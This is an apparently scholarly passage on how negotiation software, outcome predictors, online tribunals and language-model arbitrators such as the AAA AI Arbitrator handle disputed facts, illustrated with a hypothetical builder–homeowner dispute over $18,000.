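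Suppose the builder enters $12,000 and the homeowner enters $10,000. The gap is $2,000 and the tolerance is 20% of $12,000, or $2,400, so they settle at $11,000. If the homeowner had entered $9,000, the gap of $3,000 would have been too wide. The main benefit of the method is that the builder would not then have learned her figure, and so could not have used it as a starting point for the next negotiation.

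The disputed fact still affects the result because it shapes what each party expects from a hearing. Say the builder thinks he has a 70% chance of winning his $18,000, so he expects to win $12,600 on average. The homeowner puts his chance at 55%, so she expects to lose $9,900 on average. If a hearing would cost each of them $2,000 that they could not recover, he should accept anything above $10,600 and she should pay anything below $11,900. Any figure between those two leaves both better off than they expect to be after a hearing, even though they disagree about the evidence.

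If he thinks his chance is 80% and she thinks it is 40%, he will want at least $12,400 and she will pay no more than $9,200. If both bid honestly, the gap of $3,200 exceeds the tolerance of $2,480, so the bids produce no settlement, but no amount would have suited both of them anyway. Blind bidding therefore works best when the parties' views of the evidence differ by less than the cost of a hearing. A party can also gain by exaggerating a little. A builder who would take $10,600 gets a better midpoint by asking for $12,000, as long as he does not ask for so much that the deal fails.

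The $11,000 is about 61% of the claim. A tribunal could not award that sum if the only question was whether she ordered the work. If she never ordered it, she has paid $11,000 she did not owe, and if she did, the builder has lost $7,000. Some people will still see a compromise as a fair response to real doubt.

DEUS was an early tool for negotiation in court cases. According to Lodder and Zeleznikow's *Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution*, it displayed the two sides' positions side by side and calculated how far apart their goals were. The parties had a settlement when the difference was zero.

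Family_Winner, which Emilia Bellucci and John Zeleznikow built for separating couples, handles disputes over several items at once. Each party says how much they value each item, and the program gives it to whoever values it more. Bellucci and Zeleznikow explain in *Developing negotiation decision support systems that support mediators* (2005) that the program allocates issues one at a time and adjusts the parties' stated preferences as it goes, using trade-offs and chances for compensation. If an issue is too contentious to allocate, the program prompts the user to split the least contentious issue into smaller parts until the parties can agree on something.

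The builder and the homeowner might have three side issues to settle, which they rate by sharing out 100 points.

| Issue | Builder's points | Homeowner's points | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon she pays | 60 | 20 | Builder |
| Whether he repairs some cracked tiles | 10 | 65 | Homeowner |
| Whether he may advertise with photographs of the house | 30 | 15 | Builder |

The builder gets 90 of his 100 points and the homeowner gets 65 of hers. If they had split every issue down the middle, each would have had 50. (The figures are invented, and the real program's adjustments are more complicated.)

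The method helps when the parties want different things, so it has little to offer on the $18,000, which both want. The ratings also don't depend on whether she ordered the work. That may be acceptable between two adults arguing about tiles, but it is harder to accept in the disputes the program was made for. *Framing a Knowledge Base for a Legal Expert System* describes Family_Winner as allocating non-monetary items too, such as custody of a child. Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, warned in a 2017 speech that family law treats children's interests as paramount, whatever the parents want from the negotiation. If one parent says the other is violent, somebody needs to find out whether that is true before anyone trades custody for the house.

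### Predicting from past cases

Split-Up, the Australian program for dividing property after a divorce, gave each party a prediction of what a court would do. Negotiators call this a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Without this prediction, a person may accept an offer worse than what a court would award or refuse one that is better.

Zeleznikow (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes how the group built the system using 103 ordinary, unreported judgments from the Melbourne registry of the Family Court. PhD students, who were not lawyers, read the judgments and converted the text into a database. With help from family lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, the group then modelled the subject as 94 separate argument structures, using rules for some of the reasoning and neural networks for the rest. Splitting the problem up made sense because 103 cases would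 have been very little data for training one large network to predict a percentage directly from the facts.

The argument structures followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 separated an argument into a claim, the data that support it, a warrant explaining why they support it, and backing for the warrant. In the builder's case, the claim would be that the homeowner ordered the work, and the data would be her email. The warrant would be that people who write "go ahead" to a builder usually mean to authorise something, and the backing might be earlier cases in which courts read similar words that way.

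Split-Up used this structure to explain its results, but only after producing them. Zeleznikow acknowledges that the group "rationalised" an explanation once they were confident of the answer. He defends this on the grounds that, according to much legal theory, judges also decide first and justify afterwards. Even if they do, such an explanation is of limited use to someone checking the result, because explanations from Split-Up, like those from today's language models, could look sound even when the system had relied on something else.

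The group also rejected cases that stopped the networks from learning. Family Court judges later told them that these cases came from one "rogue judge" whose decisions often contradicted those of his colleagues. This partly justifies excluding them, but the group learned it only afterwards, and the same procedure would also have removed sound decisions about unusual families. A program trained on the remaining cases will be most confident about typical ones, but a case may be contested because it is not typical.

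The main limitation with disputed facts is in the data. A judgment records what the judge found after weighing the evidence, and the user of Split-Up has to enter equivalent findings, such as who did the housework and what each person's job prospects are. If a couple disagree about the housework, each can enter their own version and get a different prediction. In the same speech, French described such tools as estimating the probability of an outcome "given a particular set of facts". He thought one might serve as a kind of early neutral evaluator, but such a tool needs someone to supply the facts first.

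Suppose a predictor trained on building cases gives the builder a 90% chance of winning if the client ordered the work and 10% if she did not. (The outcome is uncertain either way because of arguments about price and paperwork.) If the email makes it 60% likely that she ordered it, his overall chance is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. If the email was about another job and the probability that she ordered the work is only one in three, his chance falls to about 37%. The predictor's estimates are the same in both calculations. The result changes because the email is interpreted differently, and the predictor cannot interpret the email.

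A well-known study, *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Lampos, 2016), seemed to avoid this by working directly from text. The researchers took 584 cases, in half of which the court had found a violation, and trained a program to find which words and topics went with each result. The program was right 79% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The section of the judgment that sets out the circumstances of the case was especially useful for prediction.

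The objection is that the court wrote that section itself. The program was given the court's own account of the facts, published together with the decision, rather than what the applicant and the government had submitted. Judges who have decided that there was a violation may well choose and describe the facts accordingly. The four researchers acknowledged that the court's wording could reflect its view of the case. They used judgments because they did not have the original applications, and argued that the two kinds of text were similar enough for the test to be informative.

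Later work gives reason to be cautious. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, reported an average accuracy of 75% with a similar method. When they trained the program on older cases and tested it on newer ones, as real forecasting requires, the average fell to between 58% and 68%. They also got 65% using only the judges' surnames, which shows that a program can reach that accuracy without interpreting any evidence.

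Prediction can still be useful. If most builders with no signed order lose, this builder would benefit from knowing that before he pays a fee. *Making Intelligent Online Dispute Resolution Tools available to Self-Represented Litigants* (Esteban de la Rosa and Zeleznikow, 2021) mentions a simulator that Singapore was developing for motor accident injuries, to help people judge an insurer's offer before they sue. A tool like that could work well where the facts are fairly standard and the argument is mostly about the amount.

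### Passing the question to a person

If the parties to a Civil Resolution Tribunal dispute can't agree, a tribunal member, not the tribunal's software, decides who is telling the truth.

The builder could not take his $18,000 claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal. British Columbia's *Tribunal Small Claims Regulation* (2018) caps small claims there at $5,000, and *Civil Resolution Tribunal BC* (Mortazavi, 2026) still gave that limit in October 2026. Condominium disputes have no limit, and since March 2026 the tribunal has been able to award up to $75,000 for sharing an intimate image without consent. Suppose instead that the builder's extra work cost $4,800.

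After using the Solution Explorer, the builder files a claim and the homeowner receives a notice. If she responds, they can negotiate on a private online platform. If that fails, a case manager on the tribunal's staff tries to help them reach an agreement, which the tribunal can turn into an enforceable order. If they still disagree, both upload their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member decides the case, normally from the written material alone. The member can hold a video hearing if it seems necessary. The decision is enforceable like a court order, and the tribunal publishes it.

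The member is the first person in this process whose job is to decide what the email meant. The earlier steps either rely on an assumed answer or are meant to make one unnecessary.

Most claims never reach that stage. In the year to March 2025, members made final decisions in 1,081 small claims, while 1,044 ended in default or non-compliance decisions, most of them because the respondent had not replied. In a default, the tribunal generally assumes that the respondent is liable. A homeowner who ignores the notice will therefore lose as though she had ordered the work, and no one will have weighed the email. She can ask the tribunal to cancel the decision. It decided only 83 such requests that year and granted 73, usually because the respondent had never received the notice.

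Monthly figures the Civil Resolution Tribunal had posted by August 2026 show the same pattern more strongly. Of the 548 small claims it closed in the month reported, 232 were withdrawals, 190 were default or non-compliance decisions, 104 were final decisions and 22 were recorded agreements. Some of the withdrawals will have followed a private settlement. The tribunal still had 6,735 small claims open, up from 4,589 in March 2025 and 1,392 in March 2022. Small claims closed in 2024/2025 had taken an average of 250 days. The tribunal attributed the delays to rising volumes and too few staff and members.

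In British Columbia, an $18,000 claim would go to the small claims division of the Provincial Court, where the *Small Claims Court Monetary Limit Regulation* (2005) sets the maximum at $35,000. One of that court's cases shows how a person can handle a disputed fact in a way that a questionnaire cannot. Castanet's *Vernon man on hook for $14k after dispute with plumbing company* describes a company called to fix a water pump at a rural property. The company then installed a water line and did septic and plumbing work, much of it while the owner was in jail, and billed him more than $34,000. His mother had authorised two small jobs.

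The judge found the company's records vague and based largely on hearsay, and held that there was no contract with either of them. But the owner had also shown little interest in what the company was doing on his land. After going through the hours, mileage and parts, the judge decided that $14,500 was a reasonable value for the work and deducted the $500 his mother had paid. The owner would have paid nothing under a simple rule that clients owe only for what they order, but whether he ordered the work was not the only relevant question. A rule-based program would have handled this only if its designers had anticipated it.

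A judge can also use gaps in the evidence to decide a disputed fact. *No Place I'd Rather Be* (2026), a note by the law firm Miller Thomson, covers *Rather Be Plumbing v Kimber*, in which a plumber and a property owner had no written agreement on the scope of the work. The British Columbia Supreme Court awarded the plumber $19,525.60, after deducting $10,000 for work that he had invoiced but the owner said was never done. The court deducted that amount because the plumber had the burden of proof and offered no evidence about the work.

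The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer, for separating couples, also relied on people for anything its users could not agree on. A couple paid €100, and each partner separately entered their wishes for the children and details such as age, income and education. The platform explained the legal rules on matters like child support. Its algorithms searched for points of agreement and proposed solutions, and an independent lawyer reviewed the final agreement. If the couple rejected the proposals, they could pay another €360 for a mediator or ask an adjudicator for a binding decision.

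Asking both partners the same questions brings out disagreements early, such as over who earns what, but the platform could not resolve them. The lawyer reviewed the agreement but could not tell from it alone whether both partners had accepted a false income figure.

Rechtwijzer aimed to cover its costs from fees but never did. Zeleznikow attributes this to commercial reasons unrelated to its quality, and much of the Canadian tribunal's success to the government making people use it. The second point needs some qualification, because the tribunal has exclusive jurisdiction over only two types of accident claim. For most of its other claims, a court is supposed to leave the case to the tribunal unless fairness requires otherwise. A claimant can still proceed there against someone who will not cooperate, whereas on Rechtwijzer nothing was binding until the couple asked for adjudication.

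### Reading the documents

Large language models can read the builder's email directly. Some early experiments in dispute resolution used them as mediators. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Šavelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an experimental platform built on GPT-4 that could reword an angry message before the other party saw it, draft a message for a human mediator to edit and send, or write to the parties on its own.

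*Robots in the Middle* (2024), by a group including the same three researchers, tested the idea on 50 invented disputes. Models and human annotators each read the parties' conversation, chose a type of intervention and wrote a message. In blind comparisons, evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, and its message as good as or better than the human's in 84%.

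These results are impressive for mediation, though the humans were annotators and experienced mediators might have done better. They provide little evidence about fact-finding. A mediator's message is good if it helps the parties talk, and it can do that without being right about what happened. In the builder's dispute, a good message might ask both parties what they had discussed on site before she sent the email. That question addresses the weak point in his case, which no earlier tool would have identified. The test did not cover the next step, deciding whose answer to believe.

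An AI mediator that can read the case file can also influence the result by hinting at who would win. If the model wrote to a party that her email "appears to confirm the order", she might settle because of that sentence, and nobody would review it. Other systems are designed to make findings openly. The AAA-ICDR, an American arbitration organisation, has one that drafts a complete award in documents-only construction cases for a human arbitrator to approve. How often a model interprets the evidence correctly has to be measured separately.

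### The reported robot judges

The best-known report of a machine that reads the documents and decides the case is about Estonia's "robot judge". It comes from a 2019 *Wired* article, which Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa cite.

In 2022, Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human ones, either for small claims or for court proceedings in general. It said it was looking for procedural steps to automate. The plan reported in 2019 is not evidence that a machine can decide contested facts, because no such machine was ever used in a case.

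China set up three internet courts in 2017 and 2018, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, to hear internet-related disputes. According to accounts from those years that Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa draw on, a person thinking of suing could get an automated report on the risks, based on court data and similar cases. The report was partly meant to encourage settlement. The system could also write the complaint from options the user selected. Both functions belong with the guides and predictors described above, because they work from what the user has entered.

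The courts have automated one evidence task, checking whether an electronic record has changed. A party can register a digital fingerprint of a file on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation, if the file still matches its fingerprint, a court may accept that nobody has tampered with it since registration, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would help the builder if the homeowner claimed he had edited her email after he registered it. It would not show that the email was genuine before then, or help establish what "as discussed" referred to.

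In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place. That assistance can still be extensive. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen, which is not one of the three internet courts, introduced a language-model system that drafts judgments for its judges.

### Decision support or decision-making?

The usual way to sort these tools is Zeleznikow's distinction between software that helps someone decide and software that automates the decision. He describes decision support as managing knowledge, meaning that the system stores and presents what a person needs to decide. The table applies this distinction to the builder's dispute and adds a question that the distinction leaves out.

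| Tool | What produces the outcome | Does anyone weigh the email? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer | The user's own next step | No | Support |
| Marketplace-style rule | A required record, such as a signed order | No | Decision-making |
| Blind bidding | A formula applied to two bids | Only the parties, privately | Decision-making, by consent |
| Family_Winner | The parties, if they accept the proposed trade | No | Support |
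| Split-Up-style predictor | The parties, using the forecast | No | Support |
| CRT default decision | A member, who assumes liability | No | A person decides |
| CRT final decision | A member, after reading the evidence | Yes | A person decides |
| LLMediator | The parties, after the model's messages | The model might | Support |

The categories fit the tools reasonably well, but they do not show whether anyone has judged the disputed fact. For example, a tribunal member can make a default decision without examining the evidence. Blind bidding is automatic once the parties submit their bids, but it seems fairly harmless because both parties agreed to it and chose their own figures.

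The distinction between supporting a decision and making it is also weakest when the user has no lawyer. A judge who sees a forecast of 58% can compare it with the file, and a lawyer can tell a client why her case is different. A homeowner without a lawyer may treat the forecast as the court's answer and pay. In that case, the tool has in practice decided the dispute. Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa want unrepresented people to have such tools but argue that regulators should classify this use as high-risk, because the people relying on the forecast generally lack the legal skill to question it.

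## The AI arbitrator that drafts an award for a human to sign

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations. On 3 November 2025, the AAA and its international arm, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, launched the AI Arbitrator, which reads both sides' documents and drafts the award. A human arbitrator must review each draft and sign the award before it becomes binding. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the system as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

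At launch, the system took only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, described the first cases as ones without "complex factual issues". The builder's $18,000 claim looks like a good fit in one respect, since the record is only an email, some photographs and an invoice. But it is still hard to tell what the homeowner meant by "go ahead as discussed", and a documents-only procedure doesn't make that any easier.

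### From filing to award

The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026.

Both parties must opt in. The builder files online and pays $2,500, and the homeowner then has ten business days to accept the process. If she refuses, he gets his money back, and if their contract requires arbitration with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the case moves to the ordinary procedure. If the contract has no such clause, he needs her signature on an arbitration agreement before he can file. The first edition of the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) started the timetable once the homeowner responded or her deadline passed, which could have been read as treating silence as consent. The current edition starts it only if she has agreed.

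The builder then has ten business days to file his statement, exhibits and legal authority, the homeowner has ten to answer, and the builder has ten to reply. If she agrees to the process and then files nothing, the case goes ahead on his documents. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a monthly update from January, the platform flags such gaps for the arbitrator. She is better off than she would be with a default decision in British Columbia, because the rules do not assume she is liable and a person still has to review the result.

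The software could first misread the email when it describes the exhibits. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains that after the claimant uploads his exhibits, the AI writes descriptions that users can edit. If it describes the email as "client's approval of the extra work", the builder has no reason to change that. If the homeowner notices, she can dispute the description in her own submission.

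The AI and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties have submitted. If neither party's statement explains what the parties discussed on site, the record will not show what "as discussed" referred to. The rules include no step for the arbitrator to question the parties, but they let the arbitrator settle procedural points left open.

The AI then summarises the claims, the evidence and each side's position, lists the key issues, and builds a timeline. Both parties can comment on these summaries. This is the homeowner's best chance to catch a misreading of her email, and she is well placed to do so because she wrote it.

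Published accounts disagree about when the human arbitrator is appointed. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts the appointment after the parties have commented on the summaries, while the National Law Review puts it before the AI has written the case summary. The rules fix no date and provide only that the AI selects one person from the roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and drafts the award after the feedback stage. But the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes a workflow in which the arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and comments on its analysis before the AI drafts the award. The arbitrator must therefore be in place before the analysis begins, whether the appointment comes before or after the parties' feedback.

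An arbitrator who sees the issues first can add a question, such as which job the email was about, before the software proposes an answer. In the October 2025 description, the arbitrator reviewed only a finished draft.

Somewhat oddly, the software picks the person who will check its work, and the rules do not give its selection criteria. However, the arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another.

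The AI then analyses the key issues, and the parties see nothing more until they receive the signed award. Suppose the summary quoted the email correctly, but the AI wrongly concludes that the email approved the extra work. The homeowner cannot object to a conclusion she has not seen, so only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

The draft award gives brief reasons and cites the record, so the arbitrator can go straight to the email. But an accurate citation doesn't prove that the AI understood the email, so the arbitrator would still have to check whether anything besides the builder's statement shows what the parties had discussed.

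The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, so the analysis, the arbitrator's comments, the draft and any revision normally have to fit into about a week. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the homeowner learns from the award that the arbitrator accepted a wrong reading of her email, she cannot ask the arbitrator to reconsider it. Parties who find this too risky can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

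### What the parties' check covers

*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". How much protection the parties provide depends on the kind of mistake. The table gives three invented summaries of the builder's evidence.

| The AI's summary | Is it faithful? | What the homeowner can do |
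|---|---|---|
| "The homeowner wrote, 'Go ahead with the extra work.'" | No, it misquotes her | Point to the email, which proves the mistake |
| "The homeowner approved the extra work by email." | Doubtful, since it presents the builder's reading as a fact | Object, though the builder will say it is correct |
| "The builder says the email was about the extra work. The homeowner says it was about the next stage of the original job." | Yes | Nothing, because it contains no error |

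The faithful summary in the last row shows the limits of the check. The whole $18,000 depends on which account the AI accepts, and it chooses after the homeowner's last chance to comment. The parties can check whether the AI has summarized each side's claims accurately, but not how much weight it gives the late invoice or whose statement it accepts.

In the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, its president, Bridget McCormack, explains that showing people summaries of their own claims can also strengthen procedural fairness and make parties more willing to accept the outcome. That is a worthwhile aim, but a homeowner could recognise her case in a perfect summary, accept the award, and still have lost because the software misread her email.

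Documents-only cases still seem to raise the problem of credibility whenever the parties file written statements that conflict. If the builder writes that the two of them agreed to the extra work on site and the homeowner writes that they never discussed it, the arbitrator has to believe one of them, and has less to go on than at a hearing. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter's essay from May 2026, argues instead that without live witnesses there is no concern about AI deciding whether a witness is believable. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note, asks how the system will take credibility into account as the AAA expands it, but the builder's small case already raises that question.

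### Development, cost and results

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing.

An award, like the judgments behind Split-Up, the Australian property-division program, records findings and usually does not reproduce the exhibits. If the developers trained the system only on awards, it will have learned more about how arbitrators write up their findings than about how they reach them. Feedback from arbitrators might make up for some of this, but the AAA would have to test the system on full case files to find out.

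The builder's $2,500 covers the AAA's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay, and the homeowner would pay another $2,500 if she filed a counterclaim. The fee is about 14% of an $18,000 claim, but it would be more than half of a $4,800 claim.

The American Arbitration Association claims cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, says the AAA-ICDR forecasts savings of 30–50% in cost and about 25–30% in time. A contributor to a round table reproduced by Alvarez & Marsal (2026) projects savings of 30–50% in cost and 20–35% in time.

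The AAA's claim deserves some caution. Its October 2025 FAQ already gave savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, which it attributed to "early testing", but according to Quinn Emanuel, the system had still not issued its first award in March 2026. The product page now attributes almost the same figures to "early results", but does not give the number of cases or specify whether the cost figure includes the parties' lawyers' fees.

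The deadlines in the rules give a rough check on speed. If both sides use all their time, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. A counterclaim can add two weeks, and each party can request a five-day extension in each submission period. The process can be faster if the parties file early, but some of the time saved then comes from the parties rather than the software.

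None of these figures measures whether the drafts are right. As of late 2026, the AAA does not appear to have published how many cases parties have filed, how many awards arbitrators have signed, how often they changed the draft, or whether anyone has challenged an award. According to its product page, it has nevertheless expanded the system from construction cases to include two-party, documents-only commercial cases.

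Quinn Emanuel partly attributes the slow start to the need for both parties to agree to the process, either in advance or once they are in dispute. In the builder's case, a homeowner who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster process. Builders could write it into their standard contracts, but clients would then be agreeing to it before they knew what the dispute would be about.

### How closely the arbitrator looks

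Many of the practitioners' objections concern what the human arbitrator does with the draft. Mondaq's article criticizes the AAA for not having published firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the award. The New York lawyer Omer Er argues in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, that the arbitrator must actively edit the draft rather than passively endorse it.

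The American Arbitration Association (AAA) replies that arbitrators receive special training in reviewing AI-generated analyses, validate every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness", and are responsible for correcting any mistakes. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, a response from June 2026, the AAA calls the human role "central". The newer workflow is a better answer than any of these assurances because it gives the arbitrator a task before a complete draft exists.

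Still, the rules don't require the arbitrator to open the exhibits or record that they did. The supporter's essay predicts that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few dozen cases, but the vigilance seems unlikely to last once the work becomes routine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would also be a greater worry in those later cases.

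The fee is $2,500 for every claim, which limits how much time the human arbitrator can spend on each one. The rules do not specify how the AAA divides the fee. If the arbitrator received half and charged $400 an hour (both figures are invented), that would pay for about three hours. This should be enough time to review the builder's email, photographs and invoice, but only a small part of the evidence in a commercial case with 300 exhibits.

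Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would be interested to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The AAA could publish this without revealing anyone's identity. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody was checking them. The rate at which arbitrators changed findings of fact would be more useful, particularly if the AAA also gave them some drafts with deliberate mistakes to see whether they noticed.

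### Past awards and enforceability

Arbitration is usually private, so critics have asked how the AAA could use the awards as training material. The Mondaq writer assumes that the AAA treats internal use as exempt from confidentiality. The AAA replies in its FAQ that the training gives the system expertise in construction while "protecting confidentiality", but does not explain how.

Er is concerned about what the system may have learned from the awards. If past arbitrators shared a bias, the software could apply it consistently, and could be slow to recognise an argument that the old awards do not contain. Suppose that most of the arbitrators had treated "go ahead" emails as approval for whatever the builder later billed. A system trained on their awards might do the same, and a reviewer with a similar background might find that natural. Quinn Emanuel point out, however, that working from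 past outcomes makes results more predictable. That helps parties decide whether to settle, provided the earlier awards were right.

Enforceability matters because a winning party may need a court to make the other side pay. Er warns that a losing party might ask a court to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to the AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

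The American Arbitration Association's (AAA's) main defence is that the parties consent to the process. They agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The words "revising as needed" are new in the February 2026 edition of the rules, though the first edition already let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft. The AAA's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* instead describes a human arbitrator who "always decides the outcome". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the one in the rules is more informative because it shows that the arbitrator starts from a proposed result.

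It is still unclear whether courts will enforce awards that an AI drafts and a human signs, and even a supporter of the practice accepts in an essay that they may not. Didia (2026), the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, proposed in the February 2026 presentation *Practical Exposure to AI* that UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, should support enforceability "without freezing innovation".

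The rules also make a challenge hard to prove. Even if the arbitrator had signed the draft without opening the homeowner's email, the homeowner would probably have no way to show it. She never sees the draft, so she cannot compare it with the award. She can request case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential or privileged. She also agrees not to call the arbitrator as a witness.

The AAA could fairly answer that parties in ordinary arbitration do not see drafts either, and that sharing drafts would invite another round of argument. But in ordinary arbitration the arbitrator writes the draft. A possible compromise is to show the parties only the proposed findings of fact, which might fit on a single page in the builder's case, and give them a few days to point out misread exhibits.

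### The Resolution Simulator and a Canadian rival

On 4 March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator but needs only one party. The user submits documents and arguments in a commercial or construction dispute and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The law firm Dechert said it would become available in June. The AAA presents the simulator as a way to plan a case or prepare for settlement talks. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AAA also hopes that trying it will make parties less sceptical about using the AI Arbitrator in a real dispute.

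The builder could upload the email, the invoice and his account of the conversation on site. The simulator might well find that the homeowner ordered the work, since it would have only his side of the dispute. He would learn more by running it again with the strongest version of her account included. If the result changed, he would know that his claim depends on whose account of the conversation the arbitrator accepts.

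If the other party showed the homeowner the simulated decision during negotiations, it might persuade her to pay, as a court forecast might, without her realising that the software was given only that party's side. The American Arbitration Association warns against confusing the two tools, but she may not read the warning.

In August 2026, the Canadian provider ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR, a similar service for small claims. The company charges a fixed fee and promises a result in less than two months. It says the software makes the legal and factual findings and reaches a decision, and that a human arbitrator then reviews the award "to confirm that the reasoning is sound".

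Going by these descriptions, the AAA gives its arbitrator a larger role than aiADR gives its reviewers. The arbitrator has input before the award is drafted and is expressly allowed to rewrite the draft. aiADR's reviewers may do more than the announcement suggests, but checking only the reasoning would not be enough in the builder's case, because an award's reasoning can be sound even when it rests on a misread email.

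## How well language models weigh evidence

A researcher could test a language model on the builder's claim with two prompts that both ask who should win. The first would set out the terms of the contract and state that the homeowner approved the extra work by email. This settles what "go ahead as discussed" meant in the email, so the model would only have to apply the law. The second would contain the email itself, the photographs, the late invoice and both parties' statements, so the model would have to work out what the phrase meant.

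Most tests of models as judges use settled facts, as in the first prompt. These tests are easier to build because a published judgment sets out the facts in a few paragraphs. But a good score is weak evidence that the model can tell which of two statements to believe, and a bad score may only mean that the model lacks legal knowledge. The tests are more useful for checking whether a model's answer changes when something irrelevant changes. A model that is inconsistent on agreed facts is unlikely to be more consistent when the evidence conflicts.

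### Marking the answers when nobody knows what happened

Conflicting records are hard to use for testing models because the correct answer isn't known. A tribunal's finding is its best judgment on the evidence, and nobody can go back and observe the disputed events to check it. If a model disagrees with the tribunal, either may be wrong.

The easiest way to test a model without knowing the right answer is to treat the court's judgment as correct, but a model can then score well by repeating the court's mistakes. Researchers who also take the facts from the judgment run into the same problem as the European Court of Human Rights prediction study, which is that judges write up the facts knowing the result.

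Experts can mark the answers instead, but this works only as far as they agree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments and asked which argument in each pair would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

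In a staged case, the researchers know the truth because they arranged it. Two actors could play the builder and the homeowner, hold a recorded conversation on a site, exchange emails, and write statements a month later, with one told to lie. The recording would show who was right, and both models and tribunal members could read the same file. But an actor who lies on instruction doesn't have $18,000 at stake, and a staged file is probably tidier than a real one.

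In some real disputes, the correct answer also emerges later, when a DNA test, a phone record or a payslip turns up. A researcher could give a model only the annual income of robodebt recipients who eventually found their payslips, and see whether it calculates a debt or replies that the figure can't show what they earned each fortnight. Most small disputes never produce such proof, so the ones that do may not be typical.

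The remaining approach needs no answer key. The researcher changes something that should not matter, such as whose statement comes first, and checks whether the result changes. The homeowner either ordered the work or did not, so if the model finds for the builder in one version and for her in the other, one of those answers is wrong. If that happens in 20 files out of 100, at least 20 of the model's 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because a model that found for the builder every time would never change its answer and so would pass this test.

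### A simulated trial with disputed evidence

The experiment that comes closest to testing language models on conflicting evidence is a mock trial in which models play the judge and both parties. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real Chinese civil cases, each with a complaint, a defence, evidence and a final judgment. The plaintiff model presents each item of evidence and explains what it is meant to prove. The defendant model raises objections, and the judge model can ask questions. After a debate and closing statements, the judge model writes a judgment. In the main version, the judge is Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, plays both parties.

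Another run of Kimi K2.5 then scored each judgment against the real one. The overall conclusion counted for 35% of the score, the sums of money for 25%, and the choice of who was liable for 20%. The remaining 20% covered the legal basis and the handling of several parties or claims. Holding the mock trial raised the average score only from 5.11 to 5.19, compared with asking for a judgment straight from the facts. With the model GLM as the judge, the average rose from 4.98 to 5.31.

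Even here, though, the judge model normally received the facts as the real court had found them. When the researchers removed those findings in a subset of 30 cases, the score fell from 5.47 to 4.95. This result bears most directly on fact-finding. The judge model had still seen the parties argue over the evidence, yet its judgments moved further from the real ones without the court's findings. Removing the tool for looking up statutes lowered the score somewhat less, to 5.09, but with 30 cases and no margins of error, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

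Changing the order of the evidence also lowered the score to 5.09. Making the plaintiff argue more strongly raised the score to 5.82, while making the defendant argue more strongly lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff who argues clearly makes the claims and remedies more explicit. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases, in which case a more forceful plaintiff would pull the simulated judgments towards the real ones whatever the evidence showed.

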